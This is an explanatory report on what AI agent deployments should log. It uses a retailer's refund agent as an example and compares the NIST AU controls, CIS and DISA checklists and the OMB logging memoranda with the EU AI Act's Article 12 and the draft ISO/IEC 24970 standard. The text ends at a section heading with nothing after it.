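# What an AI agent deployment must log, and how logging requirements are specified for learned systems

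## What is an AI agent deployment, and what are its logs for?

An AI agent is a system in which a trained model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process invoices. An agent deployment is one such system in use at one organisation, together with the accounts, data and people it depends on. Nobody watches each step, so the people responsible for an agent learn what it did mostly from its logs, the stored records of what happened while it ran.

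The model in most current agents is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It is a learned system because its behaviour comes largely from parameters adjusted during training rather than from rules its developers wrote. On its own, it cannot send an email or move money. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model picks the next action, and ordinary software around it carries that action out.

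### The parts of a deployment

An online retailer might use an agent to handle its customer-service email. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It can refund up to 200 euros without approval, but a member of staff must approve anything larger. The retailer bought the agent from a software company, which rents the model from an AI company. A payment service processes the refunds.

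The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request from the model for the harness to run a function, query or command. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also count permissions, memory, traces and checkpoints as parts of the harness, because an organisation can still use this layer to shape what happens before, during and after an action. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) call much the same layer scaffolding and warn that it causes failures of its own. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because the harness did not pass on all the error messages.

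The instructions are text describing the model's role and the retailer's refund policy. They steer the model but don't enforce anything, because later text in the input can override them, as Pirch and colleagues point out. The 200-euro limit may therefore fail if it is written only in the instructions, whereas a check in the harness's code stops any payment above the limit, whatever the model produces.

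Tools are the functions the agent can use, here an order lookup, a refund function and a way to send email. Each tool needs credentials, which are the keys or accounts the harness uses to call it. If every call uses one shared company account, the payment service cannot distinguish the agent's calls from a human clerk's. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents, treats the identity behind each tool call as necessary evidence because it helps an investigator determine whether accounts were badly managed or access controls were circumvented.

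Memory is information the harness keeps from earlier runs or outside sources and feeds back to the model, such as a note that this customer has complained before. Some deployments add other agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes a common pattern in which a supervising agent calls specialised agents as if they were tools. A deployment can also include human approvers. IMDA describes degrees of human involvement ranging from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. The retailer's arrangement, which requires approval only for payments above a set amount, lies between these.

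### One run, step by step

A customer writes that her coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for her money back. She paid 148 euros. Adapted from the execution model that Pirch and colleagues describe, the run goes like this:

1. The email arrives. The harness checks that it comes from a permitted channel and opens a run.
2. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model receives as input at one step: the instructions, descriptions of the tools, any stored notes on this customer, and the email itself.
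3. The harness sends the context to the AI company's servers. The model returns a tool call that asks for the customer's order.
4. The harness looks up the order under the retailer's credentials, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model.
5. The model returns a second tool call, a refund of 148 euros. The harness compares the amount with the limit, finds it below 200 and passes the request to the payment service, which returns a confirmation number. At 248 euros the harness would have stopped here and waited for a member of staff.
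6. The model writes a reply, the harness emails it to the customer, and the run ends.

The customer sees only the reply. The harness has handled far more: both tool calls, their results and whatever intermediate text the model produced.

Two different kinds of decision led to the payment. The check in step 5 is a rule that anyone can read in the code. The judgement that a broken grinder deserved a refund came from the model's parameters and isn't written in any line of code. Nobody could have listed the sequence of actions beforehand either. Many agents use "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a task. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

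### Events, log entries and audit trails

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as an "observable occurrence in a computing asset". NIST is still working through public comments on the draft, according to its *Log Management* page. A slightly wider definition fits agents better, in which an event is a change of state or circumstances that a system can detect and record. Detection matters because an occurrence that no component can detect will never reach a log. A log entry is the record of one event, and a log is a stored series of entries.

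The grinder run leaves entries in the separate logs of the harness, the payment service and the mail server. These entries become an audit trail only once something links them, such as a shared run number, so that a reviewer can follow the action from the customer's request to the 148 euros.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from logs a sufficient account of how a system was functioning, though people can disagree about what is sufficient. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI system logging, requires links between events and entries where they are needed for risk management, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

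A log can mention every action and still fail this test. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what happened. In the retailer's case, an entry reading "order lookup, success" would not show whether the agent had opened the right customer's order.

### Who can see and record what

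In the example, the software company is the provider, the organisation that develops the AI system and puts it on the market. The retailer is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The AI company is the model supplier, and the payment service is a tool provider. A retailer that built its own agent would be both provider and deployer. The traffic that passes through each party's machines determines what that party can record.

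| Party | Can record directly | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier (AI company) | The text that goes into the model and comes out; the model's full reasoning; the exact model version | Whether the harness carried out a tool call, unless a later input includes the result |
| Provider (software company) | The harness code, the standard instructions and their versions | Live runs, unless it hosts the harness or the retailer shares them |
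| Deployer (retailer) | Everything that passes through a harness it runs; staff approvals; its own order data | The model's full reasoning; the inside of outside services |
| Tool provider (payment service) | Each request, the account behind it and the outcome | The email and the context that led to the request |

Many current models generate intermediate text, called reasoning, before they answer. Some suppliers choose not to show this text to deployers. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of developer documentation, customers who use the model through its programming interface cannot see the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason and says that OpenAI offers summaries instead. A retailer using such a service can log a summary of the model's reasoning for a refund, but not the full text.

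The supplier's own records fill the gap only briefly. OpenAI's *Your data* policy says that the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible where a customer has such an exemption. Data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's retention policy.

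If the provider hosts the harness, the retailer may see very little of what its own agent does. IMDA advises organisations that buy agents to ask for logs of tool calls and access history, and to narrow what the agent may do if the seller cannot supply them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly makes developers responsible for building logging into the agent, and deployers responsible for configuring it for their setting and protecting the logs. It gives whoever runs the layer that coordinates multiple agents the job of keeping their trail coherent.

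Combining records from different parties is worthwhile for two reasons. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that the deployer's logs show how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's logs show the effects of the tool itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log, and that the agent often records its own approvals. The retailer can check its agent's log against the payment service's ledger, which the agent does not write. An agent that only edits files on a company server may leave no such outside record.

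### What the logs are for

Developers use logs for debugging. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent, much like the retailer's, that looks up order histories through an outside interface. When that interface temporarily stops accepting requests, the agent gives generic advice. This looks like a lazy answer to the customer, and developers can find the cause only by seeing the failed call in the log.

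Operators use logs for live monitoring, where speed matters most. IMDA suggests alerts for attempts at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls in a short time, with a temporary stop in serious cases. For the retailer, forty refunds to the same bank account in five minutes would be a sensible trigger.

Incident investigation starts from a known harm and examines a few runs in detail. Ezell and colleagues say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They include access because an investigator may have to rerun the same version of the system to find the cause.

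An audit checks many runs against a stated rule. Under legal accountability, the organisation must also answer to an outsider, such as a court, a regulator or the customer. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log can be evidence in that procedure but cannot replace it. A person affected by an agent's action may need to know only what the action was, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

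These uses require different records. Suppose a developer and an auditor are both looking into the same refund agent. The developer wants to know why it opened the wrong customer's order last Tuesday. She needs the whole context of that run, including the email and every error message, but not the thousands of runs that worked properly. Once she has fixed the fault, she may never look at the record again. The auditor wants to know whether any refund above 200 euros went out last quarter without approval. He needs the amount, the limit in force and the approver for every refund, but none of the emails. He cannot answer his question if even one day's records are missing.

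Nian and colleagues formalize the auditor's difficulty by checking a rule against the record, with three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the record is always insufficient, however many events the log holds. The auditor therefore cannot answer their question from a developer's log that has no approver field.

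There is less agreement on what to do about this. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) criticises treating an audit record as an ordinary log with a compliance label, and proposes producing audit evidence separately, in a fixed structure and protected against later changes. Shi and DiFranzo would instead draw separate views for developers, auditors and users from the same source record. Their approach looks cheaper to run, but a view can't show anything missing from the source record, such as who the approver was. With either approach, somebody has to work out what the auditor will ask before the agent is run.

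Public material suggests that builders have thought more about the developer's needs. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed, 4 showed independent validation and 1 showed a way to contest an action. They chose the documents for their technical detail, and the sample covers only what organisations publish, so undisclosed controls may well exist.

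### Can anyone write the list in advance?

For a conventional system, such as a database server, an organisation can use a security configuration profile, a published list that gives a required value and a test for each logging setting. The developers wrote the server's rules, so they know fairly well what kinds of events it can produce. Even so, the profile does not cover every logging decision. Scarfone and Souppaya deliberately avoid recommending details of log management because needs vary so much between organisations and change so often.

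The refund agent's harness is conventional software, so a list of events to log would work for it: every refund call, every approval and every change to the limit. Such a list is harder to write for the model. Suppose staff notice after three months that the agent refunds parcels that did arrive whenever the email mentions a lawyer. Nobody would have put mentions of lawyers on the list. The retailer can go back and count the cases if it kept the emails and the contexts, but not if it kept only amounts and approvals.

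ISO/IEC says that some of an AI system's logging needs follow from its known purpose, but that developers and stakeholders "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". For agents specifically, IMDA tells each organisation to set its own monitoring objectives and use them to decide what to log. A retailer can hardly test its agent against this advice. Logging for a conventional system can be prescribed setting by setting. Can the same be done for a system whose behaviour is learned? If only in part, which requirements can an organisation fix before deployment, and which must change as the system runs?

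## How do security profiles set logging requirements for conventional systems?

The refund agent's harness runs on a server with an operating system, a network connection and administrator accounts. For these parts, the retailer can draw on logging requirements that security specialists have developed over decades. In the United States, these requirements come in three layers. A government catalogue states general duties that could apply to any system. Baselines select from those duties according to how much harm a failure would do. At the bottom are security configuration profiles, also called checklists, each written for one version of one product. Federal agencies must follow the catalogue and the baselines, while private companies can choose to adopt any of the layers.

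### From the catalogue to the checklist

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a family called Audit and Accountability (AU). AU-2 covers which types of event to log. AU-3 requires each log entry to record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and under whose identity. AU-9 requires that logs be protected against unauthorised access, alteration and deletion, AU-11 requires that they be retained, and AU-12 requires the system's components to produce the entries.

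None of the five contains a list of events. AU-2, as reproduced in STIGViewer's *Event Logging*, requires an organisation to identify what its system can log, choose which of those events to log, explain why the choice is adequate for investigating incidents, and review it. Cloudaware's *AU-2 Event Logging* shows a blank for "organization-defined event types that the system is capable of logging". AU-12 then requires log entries for whichever types the organisation chose, according to Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces the controls. An organisation can therefore satisfy AU-12 with a badly chosen list, and the written explanation required by AU-2 is the only safeguard against this.

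NIST took the same approach in SP 800-171, its requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information. CSF Tools' *03.03.01* gives password changes, failed logons and the use of privileged functions as examples of event types, but the organisation again chooses which types to log.

A companion publication, SP 800-53B, sorts the controls into low, moderate and high baselines. An agency rates how badly losing confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm it, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline.

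| Control | Low baseline | Moderate adds | High adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event types | The organisation chooses, explains and reviews | Nothing | Nothing |
| AU-3, content of entries | The basic fields | Further fields that the organisation defines | Nothing |
| AU-9, protection | No unauthorised access, change or deletion | Only some administrators may manage logging | Storage on a physically separate system; cryptographic protection |
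| AU-11, retention | A period that the organisation defines | Nothing | Nothing |
| AU-12, generation | Components produce the entries | Nothing | One system-wide, time-ordered audit trail; authorised staff can change what the system logs within a set time |

The duty to choose which events to log is now the same at every level. Open Security Architecture's *AU-02 Auditable Events* preserves an older revision in which the moderate baseline added a periodic review of the event list, and the high baseline added a system-wide audit trail and control over which components record what. NIST has since withdrawn all of AU-2's add-ons, as Open Security Architecture notes, and the review now applies to everyone. The higher baselines mostly make the log harder to tamper with and easier to search, without making it cover more.

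An overlay adjusts a baseline for a particular type of system or use. For example, the Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standard* (2024) provides for filling in the blanks with values from outside overlays, such as the one for High Value Assets, the government's most sensitive systems. NIST is drafting overlays for AI systems.

For common products, published checklists list the events to log. NIST's older guidance on AU-2, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, referred readers to checklists and configuration guides for "recommended lists of auditable events". The two dominant collections come from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). CIS publishes Benchmarks for operating systems, databases and cloud services. Their Level 1 settings should be practical almost anywhere, while Level 2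 is for places where security matters more than convenience or performance. DISA publishes Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs) for the US military. Each rule in a STIG has one of three severity categories.

### One rule from setting to result

On a Linux server, the file `/etc/sudoers` determines who may run commands with administrator rights. An intruder who adds one line to it can give an ordinary account control of the whole machine. CIS and DISA therefore both have a rule that changes to this file must leave log entries. The required value is a single line in the configuration of Linux's audit system:

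`-w /etc/sudoers -p wa -k scope`

The first part names the file to watch. The second, `-p wa`, selects writes to the file and changes to its attributes, such as its owner. The last part attaches the label "scope" so that reviewers can find the entries later. Once an administrator loads the line, the kernel, the core of the operating system, produces an entry when a program changes the file. The entry contains the time, the program, the account in use and the account that originally logged in. The original account is useful because people often log in under their own names and then switch to the shared administrator account. The entry doesn't contain the file's new text, so an investigator must compare the file with a backup to see which rights changed.

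Nobody wants to check this by hand on several thousand servers. NIST maintains the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a set of formats for checklists that software can run. Within SCAP, a format called XCCDF holds the rules and groups them into profiles, and a format called OVAL holds the tests. In simplified form, the rule looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Record changes to the file of administrator rights |
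| Severity | Medium |
| Required value | The line above, with any label |
| Test | Search the audit configuration for an active line that names `/etc/sudoers` and includes both `w` and `a` |
| Fix | Add the line and reload the audit rules |
| Result | Pass if the search finds such a line, fail if it doesn't |

A scanner first checks that the rule applies. It returns "not applicable" on a Windows machine and runs the search on a matching Linux server. If an administrator has written `-p w` without the `a`, the server fails the check, because a change of ownership would not be logged. A commented-out line also fails, because the audit system ignores comments. Scanners from different companies should return the same result in each of these cases.

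A pass shows that the line is in the configuration file, but the administrator may never have loaded it, the audit service may have stopped, or the disk may be full. CIS's own procedure detects unloaded rules by checking the running rules as well as the file. Detecting the other two problems requires continuous monitoring, which a monthly checklist scan can't provide.

### The federal tiers of 2021

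Each checklist covers one product, but a large agency runs hundreds of products. In 2020 the US government discovered that attackers had entered federal networks through software from SolarWinds, a supplier of network management tools. The White House's Office of Management and Budget responded the following year by setting minimum logging requirements across civilian agencies. Its memorandum *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), known as M-21-31, defined four event logging tiers based on a ranking of logs from criticality 0, the most useful for detecting threats, to criticality 3, the least useful.

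| Tier | What the agency must have in place | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Nothing: the agency has not fully met the requirements for criticality 0 | None |
| EL1, basic | Criticality 0 logs; minimum fields and a common time format; forwarding to a central system in near real time; protection against tampering; plans for automated response and for monitoring user behaviour | 27 August 2022 |
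| EL2, intermediate | Criticality 1 and 2 logs; published log formats for the agency's own software; readable copies of the required data from encrypted traffic; agency-wide access to logs of criticality 0 and 1 | 27 February 2023 |
| EL3, advanced | Criticality 3 logs; automated response and behaviour monitoring in operation; monitoring of containers, which are isolated software packages; agency-wide access to all required logs | 27 August 2023 |

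The longest part of the memorandum is a table of more than thirty pages that lists the required logs by category. In effect, OMB filled in AU-2's blank for the whole civilian government. The Linux entry names individual log files, and the database entry includes every query a user or program runs. For mainframes, Young refers agencies to a DISA STIG, a product-specific checklist, for the exact configuration.

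Changes to security settings on Linux belong to criticality 0, and the sudoers rule fits that description. On this reading, an agency needed the rule to reach EL1, the lowest tier that counted as a success. CIS places the same rule in Level 2, its stricter level. Tier numbers therefore cannot be compared across schemes, since a server could meet all of CIS Level 1 and still lack a rule that EL1 required.

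Higher tiers required more kinds of logs but barely changed how long agencies had to keep them. Agencies had to keep almost every kind for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search it quickly, and for another 18 months in cheaper cold storage. Google Cloud logs needed only 6 months of active storage, and full copies of network traffic, which take up a lot of space, needed only 72 hours.

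### What happened when agencies tried

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity* (2023) that 3 of 23 civilian agencies had reached EL3 by the final deadline in August 2023: the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. None were at EL2, 3 were at EL1, and the remaining 17 were at EL0, including the departments of Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security.

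Some of those 17 agencies were closer to EL1 than others. Officials told GAO that the scoring was "all or nothing", so a single system below EL1 kept a whole agency at EL0. One agency had met 98 per cent of the EL1 requirements and still counted as not effective. The tally therefore shows how few agencies met all the requirements, but it is a poor measure of how much government activity went unlogged.

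Agencies most often cited storage and funding or limited resources as obstacles to compliance, with 17 agencies citing each. Twelve mentioned gaps in technology or complicated older systems, and eight mentioned staff. One agency was collecting about 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year, and an official there estimated that compliance would require 70 terabytes a day. If the 30-month retention rule applied to all of that data, the agency's stored logs would grow from about 2.6 petabytes to about 64 petabytes. Another agency estimated that it would need more than nine years to comply, or else considerably more money for contractors.

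These explanations come from the agencies themselves, and an agency that has missed a deadline has reason to blame its budget. But the three successes are consistent with the explanations, and two years was apparently too short for agencies that started from scratch. Officials from two of the three successful agencies credited work that began before the memorandum. The Small Business Administration had already started to streamline its security services, and Agriculture had been consolidating its security operations since a fiscal year 2018 OMB order.

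There is little later evidence. The US Agency for International Development told reporters that it had since moved up to EL2, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*. GAO had recommended full implementation to 19 agencies, and its follow-up page lists all 19 recommendations as open in May 2026 because the agencies had not supplied enough evidence to close them. Some may have moved up a tier or two in the meantime, but the page gives no new count.

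### The 2026 replacement

On 22 May 2026, Vought (2026) rescinded M-21-31 with immediate effect through memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. He credited the old rules with improving basic capabilities but judged some of them, such as keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use, "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies".

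OMB no longer gives agencies a long table of required logs. Agencies must instead collect logs that support 11 activities, such as determining which identity performed an operation, identifying changes to privileges and establishing how much data an incident affected. Each agency sets out in its own logging plan how it will do this. OMB now lets agencies decide much of what AU-2 leaves open, as long as their logs support these activities.

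Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each of five levels, from 0 to 4, so the agency at 98 per cent would get credit for its work. Each system still gets the level of the weakest of five elements: equipment inventory, log collection coverage, alerts generated from logs, retention, and management of stored logs.

Retention requirements have shrunk, although Vought set them out inconsistently. Under the minimum requirements, agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for 6 months and retrievable for 12. Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, requires logs to be immediately searchable for only 3 months, so an agency could reach it on time and still fail the minimum requirements.

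The deadlines run from the date the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its Logging Reference Architecture, which guides agencies on how to meet the requirements. That date was 20 August 2026, according to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. The plans are therefore due by 18 November 2026, Level 1 by 18 December, Level 2 by 16 February 2027 and Level 3 by 6 July 2027. There is no compliance record yet. The architecture includes appendices for self-assessment, and CISA also encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

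M-26-14 describes AI as a tool for attackers and for analysing logs. An agent on a federal server falls under the general rules for information systems, and the memorandum lists no event types specific to agents.

### What the profiles take for granted

The agencies complained about storage, money, staff and old equipment. In GAO's account, none of them said they could not work out what a server does. The whole method depends on being able to work this out, which is a reasonable assumption for a conventional system.

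An organisation must first know what components it has. The coverage figures in M-26-14 are shares of the equipment in an inventory, so a server missing from the inventory doesn't lower the collection score. At Level 1 an agency needs 70 per cent of a system's equipment in the inventory and logs from half of that, which could be as little as 35 per cent of all the equipment. Where one organisation controls all the parts, its customers can even inherit compliance. Cloud.gov, a hosting platform for federal agencies, offered its customers EL1 compliance in this way, according to its page *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*. The retailer can likewise inventory its harness, its credentials and its order database.

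Someone must also be able to list the events that matter. A person writing a Linux checklist can look up what happens when a program writes to a file and name the event. The list can change later. AU-2 requires reviews, and a high-baseline system must let authorised staff change what it logs within a set time, for instance to record more during an attack, as *AU-12 Audit Record Generation* explains. CISA must re-evaluate its architecture at least once a year, and agencies then have 30 days to update their plans. These procedures assume that someone can name the new event once it is needed and that a component can detect it, but no component of the retailer's system detects that a mention of a lawyer prompted a refund.

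The method also depends on settings that determine behaviour. When the audit line is loaded and the service is running, any change to the sudoers file produces an entry, regardless of who makes the change or why. Code in the harness that writes an entry before every refund call works the same way. A scanner can also confirm that an agent's instructions tell it to note its reason for each refund, but the model may still skip a note or write a reason that had nothing to do with the refund.

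Finally, the sudoers test gives the same result every time it is run on an unchanged server, and a third party can repeat it a year later from a copy of the configuration. One run of the agent can't show how reliably it writes its notes, so the retailer would have to run it on many test emails and count. It might find a note in 970 runs out of 1,000. XCCDF has results such as pass, fail, error and not applicable, but none for a success rate of 97 per cent. Somebody would first have to decide how many missing notes the retailer can tolerate and which emails make a fair test.

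## What do laws and official standards require AI systems to log?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a logging rule but sets no limit on how many records, such as refund notes, may be missing. Article 12 specifies the purposes that a provider's logs must serve and lets the provider choose which events to log and, for most systems, which fields to record. Two technical standards should eventually help providers make these choices, though both were still drafts in late 2026. Guidance written for agents is more detailed but voluntary.

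### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. It doesn't mention agents, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out, so an agent's legal category depends on what people use it for. Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of these. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, justice, and access to essential services, including credit scoring.

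The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because deciding whether to refund a customer 148 euros for a broken grinder is not among those uses. The retailer probably has to tell customers that an AI is answering them, under transparency rules in force since 2 August 2026. But Article 12 does not require the retailer to log anything.

Suppose the retailer starts selling espresso machines on credit and uses a second agent to score the applications. This agent reads each form, looks up the applicant's payment history and decides who gets a loan. It is high-risk, even if it uses the same harness and model as the refund agent. Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Help Net Security doubts that an agent could easily qualify if it uses tools and acts independently on what they return. A version that only collected documents for a human credit officer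 would be more likely to qualify. The Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

The companies behind the loan agent have different duties. The AI company has separate obligations for its general-purpose model, which doesn't become high-risk just because someone builds a loan agent on it. The software company that builds the agent has the duties of a high-risk provider, and the retailer has a deployer's duties. If the retailer bought the refund agent and repurposed it for loans on its own, it could also become the provider. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), notes that a deployer counts as a provider in certain circumstances.

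The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 to give standards bodies more time. Older compliance guides, including Help Net Security's from April 2026, still give the August 2026 date. Companies that miss the deadline risk a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although authorities must take a company's size into account.

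According to Mondaq, systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A loan agent launched in November 2027 might run for years on the same harness while the AI company replaces the model several times. Lawyers may well disagree about whether a new model is a significant change in design.

### Article 12 lists purposes, and fields only for biometrics

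The European Commission's *Article 12* requires every high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. This duty concerns what the system can do, so it falls mainly on the company that designs it. Other articles cover keeping the logs and explaining to deployers how to collect and interpret them.

Help Net Security interprets "lifetime" as the period from deployment to decommissioning, across all releases. But CEN's draft requires recording throughout the life cycle, which it defines as starting at the system's inception. On a literal reading, this would also cover the provider's own field tests.

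"Automatic" means that the system produces the entries without anyone typing them. This includes an entry that the harness writes whenever the loan agent calls a tool. It also includes a note that the model writes on why it gave an applicant a low score, although the model may skip that note in 3 runs out of 100. Article 12 does not distinguish between the two.

The logs must enable the recording of events relevant to three purposes:

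- **Identifying risks and substantial modifications.** A system presents a risk when it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights to an unacceptable degree. A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider's original assessment did not foresee, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
- **Post-market monitoring.** The provider has to follow how the system behaves once customers are using it.
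- **Monitoring by the deployer.** The retailer has to watch how the loan agent operates in its own business.

The logging must also make the system traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose". Article 12 requires nothing more for most high-risk systems. For the loan agent, it does not list timestamps, user names, model versions or tool calls. Even NIST's low baseline is more specific, since it sets the basic fields of every entry.

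Remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database, is the exception. If police use such a system to compare faces in recorded railway station footage with a watchlist, it must at least be able to log when each use started and ended, which database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the results. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could examine the matching image and question the officers who confirmed the match. The minimum doesn't include the similarity score or the software version. It also doesn't include the faces the system failed to match, so an investigator couldn't use a minimal log to count the wanted people the system missed.

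Because the article lists purposes, it works for both a medical device and a loan agent, and it won't go out of date when someone invents a new kind of tool. OMB moved the same way in 2026, when it dropped its long table of required logs. But a provider can't easily test its logs against a purpose. If the loan agent logs every score but not the payment history it retrieved, the log can show that applicants from one district are refused unusually often, but not that outdated payment records caused the refusals. The provider could argue that it had enabled the identification of a risk, while a regulator could answer that nobody can act on a risk without knowing its cause.

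### ISO/IEC 24970, clause by clause

The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is supposed to make this choice easier. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the text had just reached the final-draft stage. It was still at that stage in September, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. In mid-November the German standards institute DIN listed the ISO/IEC text as a project and offered only the 2025 draft for sale. The year 2026 in DIN's project title doesn't indicate publication, because it was already there in June.

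Clause 5 of ISO/IEC's November 2025 draft explains what logs are and sets general requirements. An entry can hold an input, an output, a decision, an error message, a snapshot of the system's state or a note that a person added later. It usually includes a timestamp, an identifier for the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity rating. These lists describe what entries can contain, so a provider could omit some of the items and still comply with the clause.

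The firmest requirement in clause 5 is for documentation. A provider's technical documentation must, where applicable, "explain and justify the specific criteria for determining relevant events" and the criteria for logging them. It must also justify any limits that storage, computing power or privacy place on the logs, and specify how the system reacts if the log's memory overflows. The loan agent's provider would have to write down, for instance, why it logs every tool call but keeps the full context for only one application in ten. An auditor could then challenge that decision before anything goes wrong. But a provider with a plausible but mistaken reason would still pass, a weakness that NIST's AU-2 control shares.

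**Clause 6** divides the design of the logging system into three decisions, and the provider must consider risk in each. For example, the provider might worry that the loan agent gives lower scores to people with foreign payslips.

1. It decides which events the system should detect. Unless some component recognises a foreign payslip, there is no event to log.
2. It decides which of the detected events are relevant. A foreign payslip is relevant here because of the risk of discrimination.
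3. It decides which relevant events to log: all foreign payslips, for example, or only those that preceded a refusal.

The same clause in the 2025 draft allows logging to change with circumstances, such as more frequent entries during a cyberattack. It says that entries "should" have timestamps, which makes them a recommendation, because ISO and IEC use "shall" for requirements. If a provider does use timestamps, they must be accurate enough for the type of event. The order of entries should match the order of events where that is technically feasible. This is a weak rule for an agent, because if the log doesn't show whether the loan agent looked up the payment history before or after it gave the score, the reviewer can't tell whether the score took that history into account.

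**Clause 7** covers triggers, which cause the system to write an entry. The 2025 draft's table of contents lists them in three groups. The last column gives illustrative examples for the loan agent.

| Group | Triggers named in the draft | Loan agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes, transmission of user information | An applicant enters an income of 40 million euros |
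| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift, logging for model development | Refusals of older applicants rise above a set level |
| Human oversight | No separate triggers named | A credit officer overrides a score |

The triggers in the automated monitoring group are harder to detect than anything in the Linux checklist. The kernel detects every write to the sudoers file because each write is a single, clearly defined event. Bias and drift are patterns across many runs, so a monitor has to compare hundreds of decisions and raise an alarm at a threshold that somebody chose. If the threshold is too high, the alarm never goes off and the log records no bias event. A reviewer who reads only the logged events would then conclude that there had been no problem.

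**Clause 8** sets out the information that logs must or should contain. *EU AI Act* (2025), by VDE, a German electrical engineering association that sells consulting on the Act, summarises the draft's contents but doesn't separate requirements from recommendations. It lists error codes and messages, their severity and impact, the state of the system, and how the system handled the error, including retries, fallbacks, notices to users and recovery. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The timestamp, which clause 6 only recommends, may therefore be required here.

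If VDE's summary is representative, clause 8 would be more useful to an agent's developer than to its auditor. Many agent failures produce no error. The loan agent might call the right tool, receive a valid response about the wrong Anna Müller and refuse the loan, with every component reporting success. An entry for the outcome of a user request would show the refusal, but it would reveal the mix-up only if it also contained the identifier the agent used for the lookup. VDE's list doesn't include tool calls or their parameters.

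Clause 9 covers storage and access. According to VDE's summary, the organisation's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs, and an outside party may receive them only if it can guarantee their security and later deletion. Annex A gives an example data structure, which is optional because the 2025 draft marks it as informative.

ISO/IEC acknowledges in the introduction to its 2025 draft that an event's relevance can change over time because of users' needs, operating conditions or interactions with other AI systems. It adds that it is often unclear whether a system can adapt its own logging or whether people have to reconfigure it. The draft's clauses on triggers and information provide terms for describing such a change, but someone still has to notice that the change is needed.

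### How the European draft turns purposes into events

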